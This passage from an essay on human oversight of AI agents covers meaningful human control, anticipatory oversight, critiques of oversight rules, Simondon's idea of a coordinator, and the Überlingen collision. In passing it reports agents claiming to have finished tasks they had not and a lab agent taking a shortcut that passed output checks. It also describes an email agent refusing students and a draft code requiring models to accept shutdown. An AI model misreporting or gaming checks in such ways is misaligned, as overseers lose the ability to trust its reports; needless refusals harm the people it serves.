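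Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might look for a gradual decline over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. This division helps with the email agent too, because someone in the university's computing service could notice that many agents were refusing students, which no single professor would see. But an organization that divides the work can lose track of it, and each person may assume that somebody else is checking.

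### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" was coined to exclude control like that of the operator with half a second. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits it to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaigning organization named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, not an article of the AI Act. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments broadly liked the idea but could not agree on what it meant, and the United States objected that it was subjective and vague.

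Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to make the idea of meaningful human control precise in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process in her that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. A sleepwalker fails this test because no reason anyone gave him would change where he walks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a person's mind to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

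*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would be different if those reasons were different. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and can take moral responsibility for its effects.

A landmine meets the tracing condition because the officer who orders soldiers to lay it knows what it does and can answer for the order. It fails the tracking condition because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, so the strongest reason against an explosion has no effect on whether one happens.

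The reverse is also possible. Suppose a hospital has a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first. It puts urgent cases at the top, and when the doctors change their priorities, its order changes to match. The company that built it has closed, the staff who installed it have left, and nobody at the hospital knows how far it can be trusted with unusual cases. The program tracks the doctors' reasons, but nobody understands it well enough to answer for using it if it fails.

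Neither condition requires a human in the loop. The C-RAM operator can be present while both conditions are unmet, if she has no time to act on any reason and doesn't understand what the computer has detected. A well-made lift can meet both with nobody watching it. The main advantage of this account over the labels is that it shows that being in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

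The main difficulty is to say whose reasons count, and which. The officer might argue that the mine tracks his reasons perfectly, since he wanted to stop anyone from crossing the field. Herman Veluwenkamp, whose work Baum and colleagues discuss, answers that the relevant reasons are the ones that really count for or against an action, whether or not they move the person in charge. The child's life is a reason against the explosion even if the officer is indifferent to it. Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with this answer: if some reasons count for everybody, then a system that responds to them behaves well but isn't under any particular person's control.

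Baum and colleagues try to address this by tying reasons to roles. The group leader has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and that reason does not apply in the same way to the journalist who wants an interview. An agent that responds to that reason is responding to the group leader's own reason. This reply works for people with well-defined jobs, and Baum and colleagues accept that their account covers only such cases.

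Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car that might brake for every pedestrian and yield at every junction, yet ignore the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The car responds well to what philosophers call proximal reasons, which concern the next few seconds, but badly to a distal reason, which concerns the whole journey. The email agent had the same fault when its refusals made sense individually but not over the week as a whole.

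The group leader could run a fairly simple test of tracking by marking a manuscript as confidential and asking the agent to share it with a colleague, then marking it as published and asking again. An agent that behaves the same both times is not tracking confidentiality. However, she can test only the reasons she thinks of, and a few successful tests do not prove that the agent will respond in less clear-cut situations.

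### Anticipatory oversight

If an agent has to respond to distal reasons, somebody has to give it those reasons before it starts. Baum and colleagues build their proposal on this point. They call it anticipatory oversight, and it is a detailed account of what a person over the loop should do. It has four steps, which she repeats:

1. **Specify.** She writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. This covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it has to stop and ask.
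2. **Let it act.** The agent works within the agenda and consults her only when one of the conditions for asking arises.
3. **Inspect.** She reads the record for patterns as well as single mistakes. She might discover the refused students here, and with them a commitment she had never thought to write down.
4. **Refine.** She changes the agenda, and the agent works under the new version.

Sheridan's supervisor also planned, instructed and learned from experience. The agenda differs in emphasis, because it limits monitoring and intervening to occasions specified in advance.

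Managers have long delegated work to people in this way, but they can ask a new assistant whether he sees why something matters, and can rely on his years of experience in other offices. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent offers no such assurance, so its user has to spell out more. They think she cannot write a complete list of rules. For example, the agent may normally turn down unsolicited press requests, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator, and other exceptions will come up later. The agenda should therefore contain reasons with their usual exceptions, in a form she can revise without retraining the agent.

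An agenda needs something to make the agent follow it. Training can incline the agent to do so. Software inside the agent can block certain actions even if the agent is inclined to take them, and software outside it can deny it access to the folder of manuscripts. Baum and colleagues hold that if the agent breaks a clear agenda, its provider is accountable for the failure.

They also hold the user answerable for a good deal. Suppose the group leader wrote a careful agenda and inspected the record conscientiously, but the agent still exposed a collaborator's draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, because she had no opportunity to act on the reasons against exposing the draft. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she took precautions against leaks in general,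 and so owes the collaborator an explanation even though she was not at fault. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether her explanation justifies or excuses what happened.

### Does it only look like control?

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection, which is that an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a list of revisions can look like control without affecting what a company's agents do. A company could produce them just to satisfy a regulator. Baum and colleagues cite earlier research on how a person in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions she did not really control, and they expect the same danger here.

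They reply only that three features make an illusion identifiable, without preventing it. An agenda that gives reasons is easier to tell from a box-ticking exercise than a bare list of rules is. Inspecting whole patterns is visibly different from merely keeping records. The user also remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is in order. Their reply seems right, but somebody still has to check, and the people best placed to do so are often the ones who produced the paperwork.

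Inspection is also hard, because a random sample can easily miss rare failures. At 40 items an hour, the email agent handles 1,600 in a forty-hour week. If the group leader reads a random 5% of them at two minutes each, she spends two hours and forty minutes. Suppose six of the 1,600 items sent out the manuscript. The chance that her sample contains at least one of them is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), and the chance that it contains two or more, enough to suggest a pattern, is about 3%. A search of the log for attachments would find all six in seconds. She will run that search if confidentiality is already on her agenda, but may well not otherwise. The agenda therefore helps her decide what to look for, even when the agent doesn't follow it.

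The log has to be accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study of deployed agents by Natalie Shapira and others, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Baum and colleagues suspect that current systems do not meet their requirements. They conclude that organizations should put off using a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that nobody can yet provide. This position is much stricter than the word "anticipatory" suggests, and it distinguishes them from anyone who would use an agenda to excuse deploying an agent.

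### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies require, for much the same reasons that Bainbridge and later experimenters gave. He also argued that the policies still provide reassurance, so governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have had to defend.

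A welfare office might buy a program to identify fraudulent claims. When critics point out that the program is often wrong, the office replies that a caseworker makes every final decision. The discussion then turns to the caseworker's diligence, and nobody has to explain why the office should use an unreliable program. Green would require the office to justify the program first, and then to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the office could use the program.

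The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned with what happens to the caseworker afterwards. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its owners. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their panel had indicated that a valve was shut when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

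A harder case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors did not criminally charge the company, and the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. But the company had one person watch a car that usually needed no help, and anyone who had read Bainbridge could have predicted that her attention would wander.

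Elish's argument also bears on anticipatory oversight, which makes the user answerable even without fault. Baum and colleagues could reply that having to explain is different from being punished, and that the provider may be fully answerable too. But employers and newspapers do not always distinguish explanation from punishment. The danger seems smaller for the group leader, who chose the agent and benefits from it, than for an employee paid to watch an agent she did not choose.

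Defenders of oversight rules have a reasonable case, drawn from several sources. Green's second step assumes that officials would hesitate to adopt a bad system if they could not point to a human overseer. Some would, but others would adopt it anyway and leave nobody in a position to stop it. Oversight can also be effective, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed for radiologists working with AI support.

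The wording of the AI Act also answers part of the criticism. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully offer a human overseer as a substitute for a sound system. Article 26 requires the overseer to have authority, which at least forbids the arrangement Elish fears most, in which a person takes the blame for something she had no power to change. These protections may not work in practice. Telling overseers about automation bias, for instance, is unlikely to be enough, since Skitka's training did not reduce the errors people make when a system fails to alert them to a problem.

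Much of the disagreement depends on what a company has to prove. Green is probably right about the rule's effect if a company can comply by giving someone a screen and a stop button. But if it has to show, for example with planted errors, that its overseers catch a useful share of mistakes, complying would produce the evidence he asks for. Article 14 could support either reading, and the missing standards may decide which one prevails.

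### Policy in late 2026

International negotiators have been slower still. Human Rights Watch called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin work on international rules, as *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

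Britain wants an agreement on AI more generally. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would commit to human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain intends to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Independent checks would partly achieve what Green wants, provided that the people doing them can examine the oversight as well as the AI system.

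*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must leave a task unfinished if the only way to complete it is to get round a rule. The email agent would therefore leave a message unanswered if the only useful answer contained the manuscript. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, but plans to apply a revised version from 2027.

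## Does coordinating machines differ from supervising them?

Sheridan's levels of automation and most rules on oversight describe a person working with one system, whereas Simondon placed people "between machines rather than over and above them". Lamarre quotes this line in *Humans and Machines* (2012) and adds that people now mostly work over or under machines.

A sceptic could answer that "between" and "above" are only metaphors, and that anyone who supervises several machines already does the coordinator's job. The best way to check is to compare the two jobs task by task.

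### Matching the two jobs

The comparison in the table below is a reconstruction, since neither Simondon nor Sheridan made it. The first column lists the coordinator's three tasks, and the second lists the supervisor's function closest to each.

| Coordinator's task | Nearest supervisory functions | Where it appears on the ten levels | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Monitoring, diagnosing | Levels 7 to 9 cover what a computer reports to a person | What the state of one machine means for another |
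| Adjusting | Instructing, intervening | Levels 2 to 6 cover who chooses an action | Choosing settings that suit each other, when each would be acceptable alone |
| Inventing | Planning, learning | Nowhere, because the scale takes the possible actions as given | A new connection between the machines |

Each of the coordinator's three tasks has a counterpart in Sheridan, but each also involves a relation between machines that the counterpart leaves out. Under Sheridan's account, a supervisor may look after such relations, and a good one would, but doesn't have to. Someone could plan, instruct, monitor, diagnose, intervene and learn for a crane, then do the same for a railway, and do both jobs well while containers pile up on the quay because no one is coordinating the two.

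Sheridan's supervisor can also approve an action, veto it or stop the machine. Simondon wrote a good deal about making machines compatible, but very little about who may stop one that is about to do harm.

### A van that arrives an hour early

Suppose a clinic in Lisbon buys vaccines from a depot in Madrid and uses two AI agents, one to arrange deliveries and one to plan the staff rota. The delivery agent books a van and enters "14:00" in a shared calendar. It works from the depot's documents, so it means Madrid time. The rota agent works in Lisbon time, as the clinic's staff do, so it books a pharmacist to sign for the delivery between 14:00 and 14:30. Lisbon is an hour behind Madrid, so the van arrives at 13:00 Lisbon time, waits half an hour and leaves before the pharmacist is due.

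Each agent did its own task correctly. The van came when the delivery agent had booked it, and the pharmacist was there at the time in the calendar. The delivery agent left out the time zone, but nobody had asked it to include it, and "14:00" would have been fine if both agents had used the same clock.

If the clinic's manager has to approve every booking, on Monday she sees a request for a van at 14:00 and, an hour later, a request for a pharmacist at 14:00. If she remembers the van, the matching times will reassure her, but they match only because the rota agent failed to convert the time properly. If the agent had converted it correctly, the bookings would have read 14:00 and 13:00, and she might well have refused the pharmacist request as an obvious slip.

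Suppose instead that she lets the agents act and monitors them. On Monday both logs show successful bookings. If she is following the van on a map on Tuesday, she sees it arrive at 13:00, and a quick phone call may still save the delivery. So monitoring can catch the failure, but only late, and only if she watches the van as well as the logs. She then has to diagnose it, and from the clinic it looks as if the rota agent booked the pharmacist too late. If she tells that agent to book people an hour earlier for every delivery, someone will be there to meet the vans from Madrid. But Porto keeps Lisbon time, so a pharmacist booked for a van from there will have left half an hour before it arrives.

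A coordinator would start with the calendar entry, because that is where one agent passes work to the other. He would interpret between them by checking which time zone each agent uses for "14:00". He could then have the delivery agent write Lisbon times, if its maker made that setting adjustable. Or he could replace the calendar with one that rejects any time without a zone, which would also protect the clinic if someone later added a third agent. He could do all of this before the first van leaves Madrid.

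The example favours him because it contains the kind of fault he looks for. If the delivery agent had ordered the wrong vaccine, the manager who reads each order would be better placed to notice. A coordinator who doesn't know that the depot is in Spain has no reason to ask about time zones, while an approver who does know might spot the problem at once. Coordinators and approvers attend to different things, but both need knowledge that the job itself doesn't give them.

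### What the levels cannot record

A second clinic could be identical except that its two agents use the same clock. The manager approves every booking in both clinics, so all four agents are at level 5. A designer who describes each clinic by its levels will write "5, 5" both times, although only one arrangement works. The later version of the scale, with four stages, gives her eight numbers per clinic instead of two, but they are still the same for both clinics.

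If she treated the two agents and the calendar as a single computer and gave that a level, the fault would be inside the computer, and the scale covers only how the computer deals with a person. Sheridan designed the scale for one person and one computer, which limits where engineers can use it but doesn't make it wrong.

The limit matters more as the number of agents grows. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two agents form one pair, five form ten and twenty form 190. These figures are maximums because many pairs never exchange anything, but the relations that somebody has to understand can still grow much faster than the number of agents. For the same reason, a coordinator's inventions can be more useful than his adjustments. If twenty agents all recorded time differently, making them compatible pair by pair could take 190 separate agreements, while a common format would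 take twenty, one for each agent. The shipping container brought a similar reduction for cranes and lorries.

Reading everything the agents send each other is hardly a practical alternative. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialized agents. Researchers asked it which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this simple question, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh also note that agents in such systems fail because they communicate poorly, for example when one doesn't request information it needs or passes on only part of the information it has.

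### The same idea in human-factors research

One can see all of this without Simondon. By 1983, the year of Bainbridge's paper, human-factors researchers had begun to look beyond one person and one computer. That year, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out what they called cognitive systems engineering.

Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, explains their central term, the *joint cognitive system*. A cognitive system is a person or intelligent device capable of "anti-entropic" behaviour, which means roughly that it can keep things from drifting into disorder. A joint cognitive system combines a cognitive system with at least one other, or with objects or rules that it uses. The manager, the two agents, the calendar and the rule that only a pharmacist may sign belong to one joint cognitive system. The missed delivery is a failure of that system, even though neither agent failed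 at its own task.

Woods held that researchers cannot study the agents, their tools and the world they work in separately and then add up the results. In the clinic, for example, each of the two agents would pass any test that left out the other. Simondon made a similar claim about machines in a text that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint. He argued that no single object can contain technicity, the quality that makes something technical, and that an object has it only when it operates in relation to others in a network. Woods concluded that researchers should observe qualified people handling real demands with realistic tools, whereas Simondon was describing what a machine is and proposed no method for studying one at work.

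Human-factors researchers also knew that good operators rearrange their surroundings. Sanderson describes a study of anaesthetists who filled their syringes before an operation and laid them out systematically, so they would have less to work out if something went wrong. Preparing the syringes this way is a small example of what Simondon called invention.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, went further and asked what a machine would need in order to be a good member of a team. They began with people, who have to meet four requirements when they work together:

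- They agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to repair misunderstandings. Klein and his co-authors call this the Basic Compact.
- They can predict what the others will do.
- They can redirect one another when conditions change.
- They keep up common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

The clinic's agents lack common ground, and a shared calendar does not provide it. Klein and colleagues saw a similar gap between people during an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff could see, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his officers had noticed it, so he called the officer to make sure.

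They also warn that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable to those who work with them, a warning missing from Simondon's praise of open machines. Suppose both agents notice the missed delivery. The rota agent starts subtracting an hour from every time in the calendar, and the delivery agent starts writing Lisbon times. The next van is due at 13:00 in Lisbon, so the delivery agent writes "13:00" and the rota agent books the pharmacist for 12:00. She leaves at 12:30 and misses the van. Both agents responded sensibly to outside information, as open machines should, but their two corrections combined to cause the same failure again.

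This work led to the remedy of designing for the relations themselves. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named two basic requirements. Users must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, start from interdependence. They list supervisory control among earlier approaches to human-machine teamwork, alongside function allocation, in which a designer assigns each task to a person or a machine. In their own approach, coactive design, designers identify how each party's work depends on the other's, then make each party able to observe, predict and direct the other as far as that dependence requires.

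In the clinic, the rota agent would need to see which clock a calendar entry refers to, and the delivery agent would need to predict that a pharmacist will wait only half an hour. Either agent, or the manager, would need to be able to get an entry changed. An engineer can check for each of these abilities before the clinic switches the agents on, but she can't do the same with an instruction to make the agents compatible.

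In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought agents might eventually join a team the way a young child or a novice can. Today's agents can discuss a plan in ordinary language, so the rota agent could ask which time zone the entry uses, but it would first have to realize that it needs to ask. Klein and colleagues also described software that manages other agents, which bears on whether the coordinator has to be a person.

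### Agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs different agents on it under fixed conditions without watching them continuously, and examines the results and logs afterwards. Passi and Singh describe three oversight practices, each with a case from the laboratory: auditing after the work, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. They don't discuss Simondon, so calling any of these practices coordination is an inference.

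The auditing case is plainly supervision, because the fault was in one agent's method and no second machine was involved. The agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output alone. The team found the shortcut only when it traced how the agent had reached its result.

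Passi and Singh's example of monitoring is closer to the clinic. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't alternate, there is an error in the data. The labels also make sense only while the fly is walking. A separate file records frame by frame whether it is, and the labels have to line up with that file.

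The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code runs without errors, the legs still alternate and the graph looks plausible. Each language's numbering is correct by its own rule, just as each of the clinic's agents used the right clock for its own job. To catch the error, someone has to know both rules and know that the data passes from one language to the other, which is interpreting in Simondon's sense. Watching the agent more closely would not help someone who lacked that knowledge. Passi and Singh say that Ryo's graphs were a practical check on the data, not a live view of everything the agent did.

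Steering combines coordinating and supervising. The team disagreed about how much to put in an agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, ready-made code and file conventions. Settling file conventions in advance is something a coordinator would do, because it makes one program's output fit the next program's input. Most of the rest is what Sheridan calls instructing, since it tells a single agent how to do a single job.

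Detailed instructions also have drawbacks. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run, which Ryo had not expected.

This evidence comes from one laboratory, whose members were testing agents more than relying on them. The Python and MATLAB error shows that incompatible assumptions arise in real work and can produce results that look good. But Passi and Singh don't report how often such errors happened, or whether people with a different job description would have caught them more often.

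### What Simondon still adds

Human-factors research now has its own terms, usually more exact, for most of what Simondon wrote on this point. His technical ensemble that includes a human being is close to a joint cognitive system, and much of what he meant by making machines compatible is establishing common ground between them. Human-factors researchers reached these ideas by studying nuclear power stations and flight decks, and their versions are easier to apply.

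Simondon looks further ahead than Johnson, Bradshaw and their co-authors. For them, directing an agent means changing what it does during shared work, whereas Simondon's idea of openness covers a machine's whole life, including its relations with machines that nobody has built yet. In the text that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, he observes that a locomotive lasts longer than a car because its makers expect people to take it apart and overhaul it piece by piece. He describes an open object as one that is always partly under construction. A clinic might buy a rota agent with a fixed time format, observe it easily and predict it perfectly, and still be unable to connect it to the delivery agent it buys three years later. The clinic therefore has a reason to ask for a margin of indeterminacy before it knows what the margin will be for. Engineers call part of this interoperability. Simondon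 adds that preserving it is the job of the person who works among the machines as well as of their designers.

Simondon also asks people to study how machines function even when the work is going well. Barthélémy explains that Simondon criticized the habit of treating technology as a set of means for human work, because it makes people forget how technical objects function. Suppose the Lisbon clinic had so far bought only from Porto. Every delivery would have succeeded, so someone who studied the clinic's work might never learn that its agents followed different clocks. Someone who studied the agents could find out before the first order from Madrid. Safety engineers also look for such hidden faults, so the difference is one of emphasis.

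Simondon is the weaker guide on authority. A coordinator who discovers the mismatch while the van is on the road needs the power to change a booking, and his role doesn't give him that power. Coordination should probably be an explicit duty of someone who also has a supervisor's powers. The two jobs differ in what a person attends to, but one person can do both if she has the time.

### How to test the difference

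An experiment could show whether the difference matters in practice. Researchers would give the same set of working agents, with the same logs and the same amount of time, to people who use agents in their jobs. Woods insists on qualified people and realistic work, so students would be a poor substitute. The "staged worlds" that Sanderson describes would suit this experiment because they are simulations that keep enough of the real work for experts to behave as they normally would.

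The researchers would randomly assign people to approve the agents' actions, monitor the agents, or coordinate them. The coordinators would have a map of every point where one agent's output becomes another's input, and instructions to check how the receiving agent interprets each output. The researchers would plant some faults inside a single agent, such as a wrong total, and others between agents, such as mismatched time zones or currencies.

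If Simondon is right, coordinators should catch more of the faults between agents than monitors do, but not more of the faults inside single agents. If they caught more of both kinds, they might just have been more alert. They might also catch fewer of the faults inside single agents, because checking the connections leaves less time for checking each agent. The researchers would then have to compare the harm from all the missed faults, and count false alarms as well. If monitors catch 30% of the faults between agents, coordinators catch 50%, and each person meets one such fault, the study needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

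A fourth group should monitor the agents in the ordinary way but have the coordinators' map. If its members did as well as the coordinators, the benefit would come from the map, and companies could give one to the supervisors they already have.

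## Must the coordinator be a human being?

An obvious remedy for the two agents at the Lisbon clinic is a third agent that could find out which clock each of them uses and have the delivery agent write Lisbon times. The manager might never hear that there had been a problem. Simondon's description of the coordinator's tasks doesn't obviously rule this out, but he thought only a living being could do the job, and he gave several reasons.

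### Why Simondon wanted a living coordinator

Simondon's simplest reason for a human coordinator is that a single thought can encompass all machines, whereas "there is not one machine of all machines" (quoted in *The Secret Life of Machines*, a 2023 blog essay on his book). A crane moves containers and a railway signal directs trains, but a person can think about both and how they fit together. Simondon concluded that the person represents the ensemble and is responsible for the relations within it.

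This argument proves less than Simondon wanted, because a coordinator has to understand only the machines in its own ensemble, and a machine can keep track of other machines without containing them. For example, the computer that retimes a city's traffic signals can hold a model of every junction, which is more than most people could keep in mind.

Simondon's deeper argument concerns memory. A machine stores whatever it records, so a tape keeps a cough in the audience as faithfully as the sonata. Human memory loses most of the detail but recovers forms, and what it retains changes how a person takes in the next thing. Simondon used Kant's terms for this, calling the living "that in which the a posteriori becomes a priori", where the a posteriori is what the mind gets from experience and the a priori is what it brings to it. For example, a port dispatcher who has worked through thirty storms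 reads the first gusts of the next one differently from a novice, whereas keeping a log of those storms doesn't change how the cranes work.

Simondon thought that memory matters to coordination because information depends on expectations. He placed information "halfway between pure chance and absolute regularity". A crane driver learns nothing from a train that always leaves on the hour, and she couldn't plan around trains that left at random. She learns something from a late train because she expected it earlier. Simondon thought it took a living being to supply and revise such expectations.

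Simondon had recordings and the calculating machines of the 1950s in mind. Alioui's *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon* (2025) starts from the puzzle of why a philosopher of technology and information completely ignored computers and software. "Completely" is a little strong, given Simondon's remarks about machines that extract cube roots, but those remarks don't help much with a language model. Each training text slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights, which changes how it handles later texts. This is closer to Simondon's description of human memory than to his description of tape.

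Simondon also held that a machine cannot pose problems. In his view, a living being can change the form of the problem it faces, while a machine only has data that alter how it works. *Life and Technology* (Barthélémy, 2015) connects Simondon's view of machines with his theory of life. On this account, living beings keep coming into existence for as long as they live. Machines are analogous to them but not identical, and a machine can function only because a living being made it. That may be true, but a machine's origin does not show that it will always need a human being, just as most children eventually manage without the parents they owe their existence to.

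### Three meanings of "need"

Simondon wrote that technical objects need a human organizer as musicians need a conductor. This could mean any of three things:

- **The working claim.** Without a person, the ensemble will break down or do its job badly. Engineers can test this by removing the person and measuring what happens, and accident investigators sometimes find out what a person's presence contributed.
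- **The purpose claim.** Without a person, the ensemble may run perfectly but will not be for anything. Performance figures don't bear on this. The relevant evidence is about where the ensemble's goals come from and who can change them.
- **The moral claim.** The ensemble ought not to run without a person, even if it could. Evidence about possible harm matters here, but so do moral arguments, such as the demand for someone who can answer for what the system does.

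An automated port that went on loading ships after everyone had died would refute the working claim. The purpose claim could still be true, since the containers would no longer matter to anybody. Simondon's text supports all three readings. His comparison with a conductor suggests the working claim, his remark that a machine depends on a human being for its "finality" suggests the purpose claim, and his statement that the person is responsible for the relations between machines suggests the moral claim.

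### Two aircraft over Überlingen

Simondon counted an airfield control tower among the key points of a network, so air traffic control is a fair test of the working claim. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

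Each aircraft also carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which uses signals from nearby aircraft to calculate whether a collision is likely and, if so, gives the pilots a spoken instruction. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

The controller noticed the danger about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller's equipment did not show him these instructions, and he repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

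In 2004, Germany's air accident investigators reported two immediate causes: the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the aviation system had not properly integrated TCAS, and that the rules for using it were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air traffic control company had for years tolerated a single controller on duty when traffic was light at night. The controller was working at two desks while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the aircraft converging could not reach him.

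In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated explicitly that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

This case gives an opponent of Simondon a strong argument. Two machines exchanged information and produced compatible instructions within seconds, but a human coordinator then unknowingly undid the result. ICAO responded by giving the machines' instructions priority over the human coordinator's.

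A defender of Simondon can use the same facts. The two TCAS units had a solution for keeping the two aircraft apart, but they could not take account of the controller's separate instructions. The failure lay in the relation between TCAS and air traffic control, and people repaired it. ICAO's rule is itself coordination in Simondon's sense, because it makes two sources of instructions compatible. But the repair was slow, since two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after a similar contradiction in January 2001, well before Überlingen.

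We can infer little from the accident about how well a properly supported controller would have done, since this one had no colleague watching with him, no working telephone and only part of his warning system. But it is strong evidence against any version of the working claim in which a person has to coordinate from second to second. It does not rule out a slower version, in which somebody has to notice that two coordinating systems can contradict each other and decide which should give way.

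### What AI agents do unaided

AI agents can attempt more general coordination than TCAS, which coordinates aircraft in only one respect. In many systems, a lead agent divides a job into parts, hands them to other agents and combines the results. People also coordinate agents themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

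The best recent figures on how much help such agents need are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on agents in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Work given to agents | Completed without human help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October 2026 |
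| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October 2026 |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October 2026 |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | August to mid-October 2026 |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone. The figures also concern tasks that people delegated, and don't show how well one agent directs others. Still, it is striking that agents did well at monitoring, a job Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to.

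Suppose a longer project needs five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success. Agents would complete all five without help about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). With a 79% chance at each step, they would succeed 31% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 95% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that no agent notices and repairs an earlier one, as a good lead agent would sometimes do. Even so, it suggests that the working claim may be true of long projects today and false of the same projects once agents become more reliable, whereas Simondon meant his claim to hold more permanently.

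Simondon would probably have put more weight on invention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped to generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that humans are "still central to AI development". That statement is compatible with the researcher's doubt.

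AI systems also produce new mathematics. In October 2026, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released results from an internal model, including computer-readable versions of many proofs. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Machines can therefore invent, at least in the ordinary sense of finding something new that works. Simondon could answer that a proof solves a problem somebody else has posed, but he would then be reserving only the choice of problems for humans, and no longer invention.

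### How cheating spreads among agents

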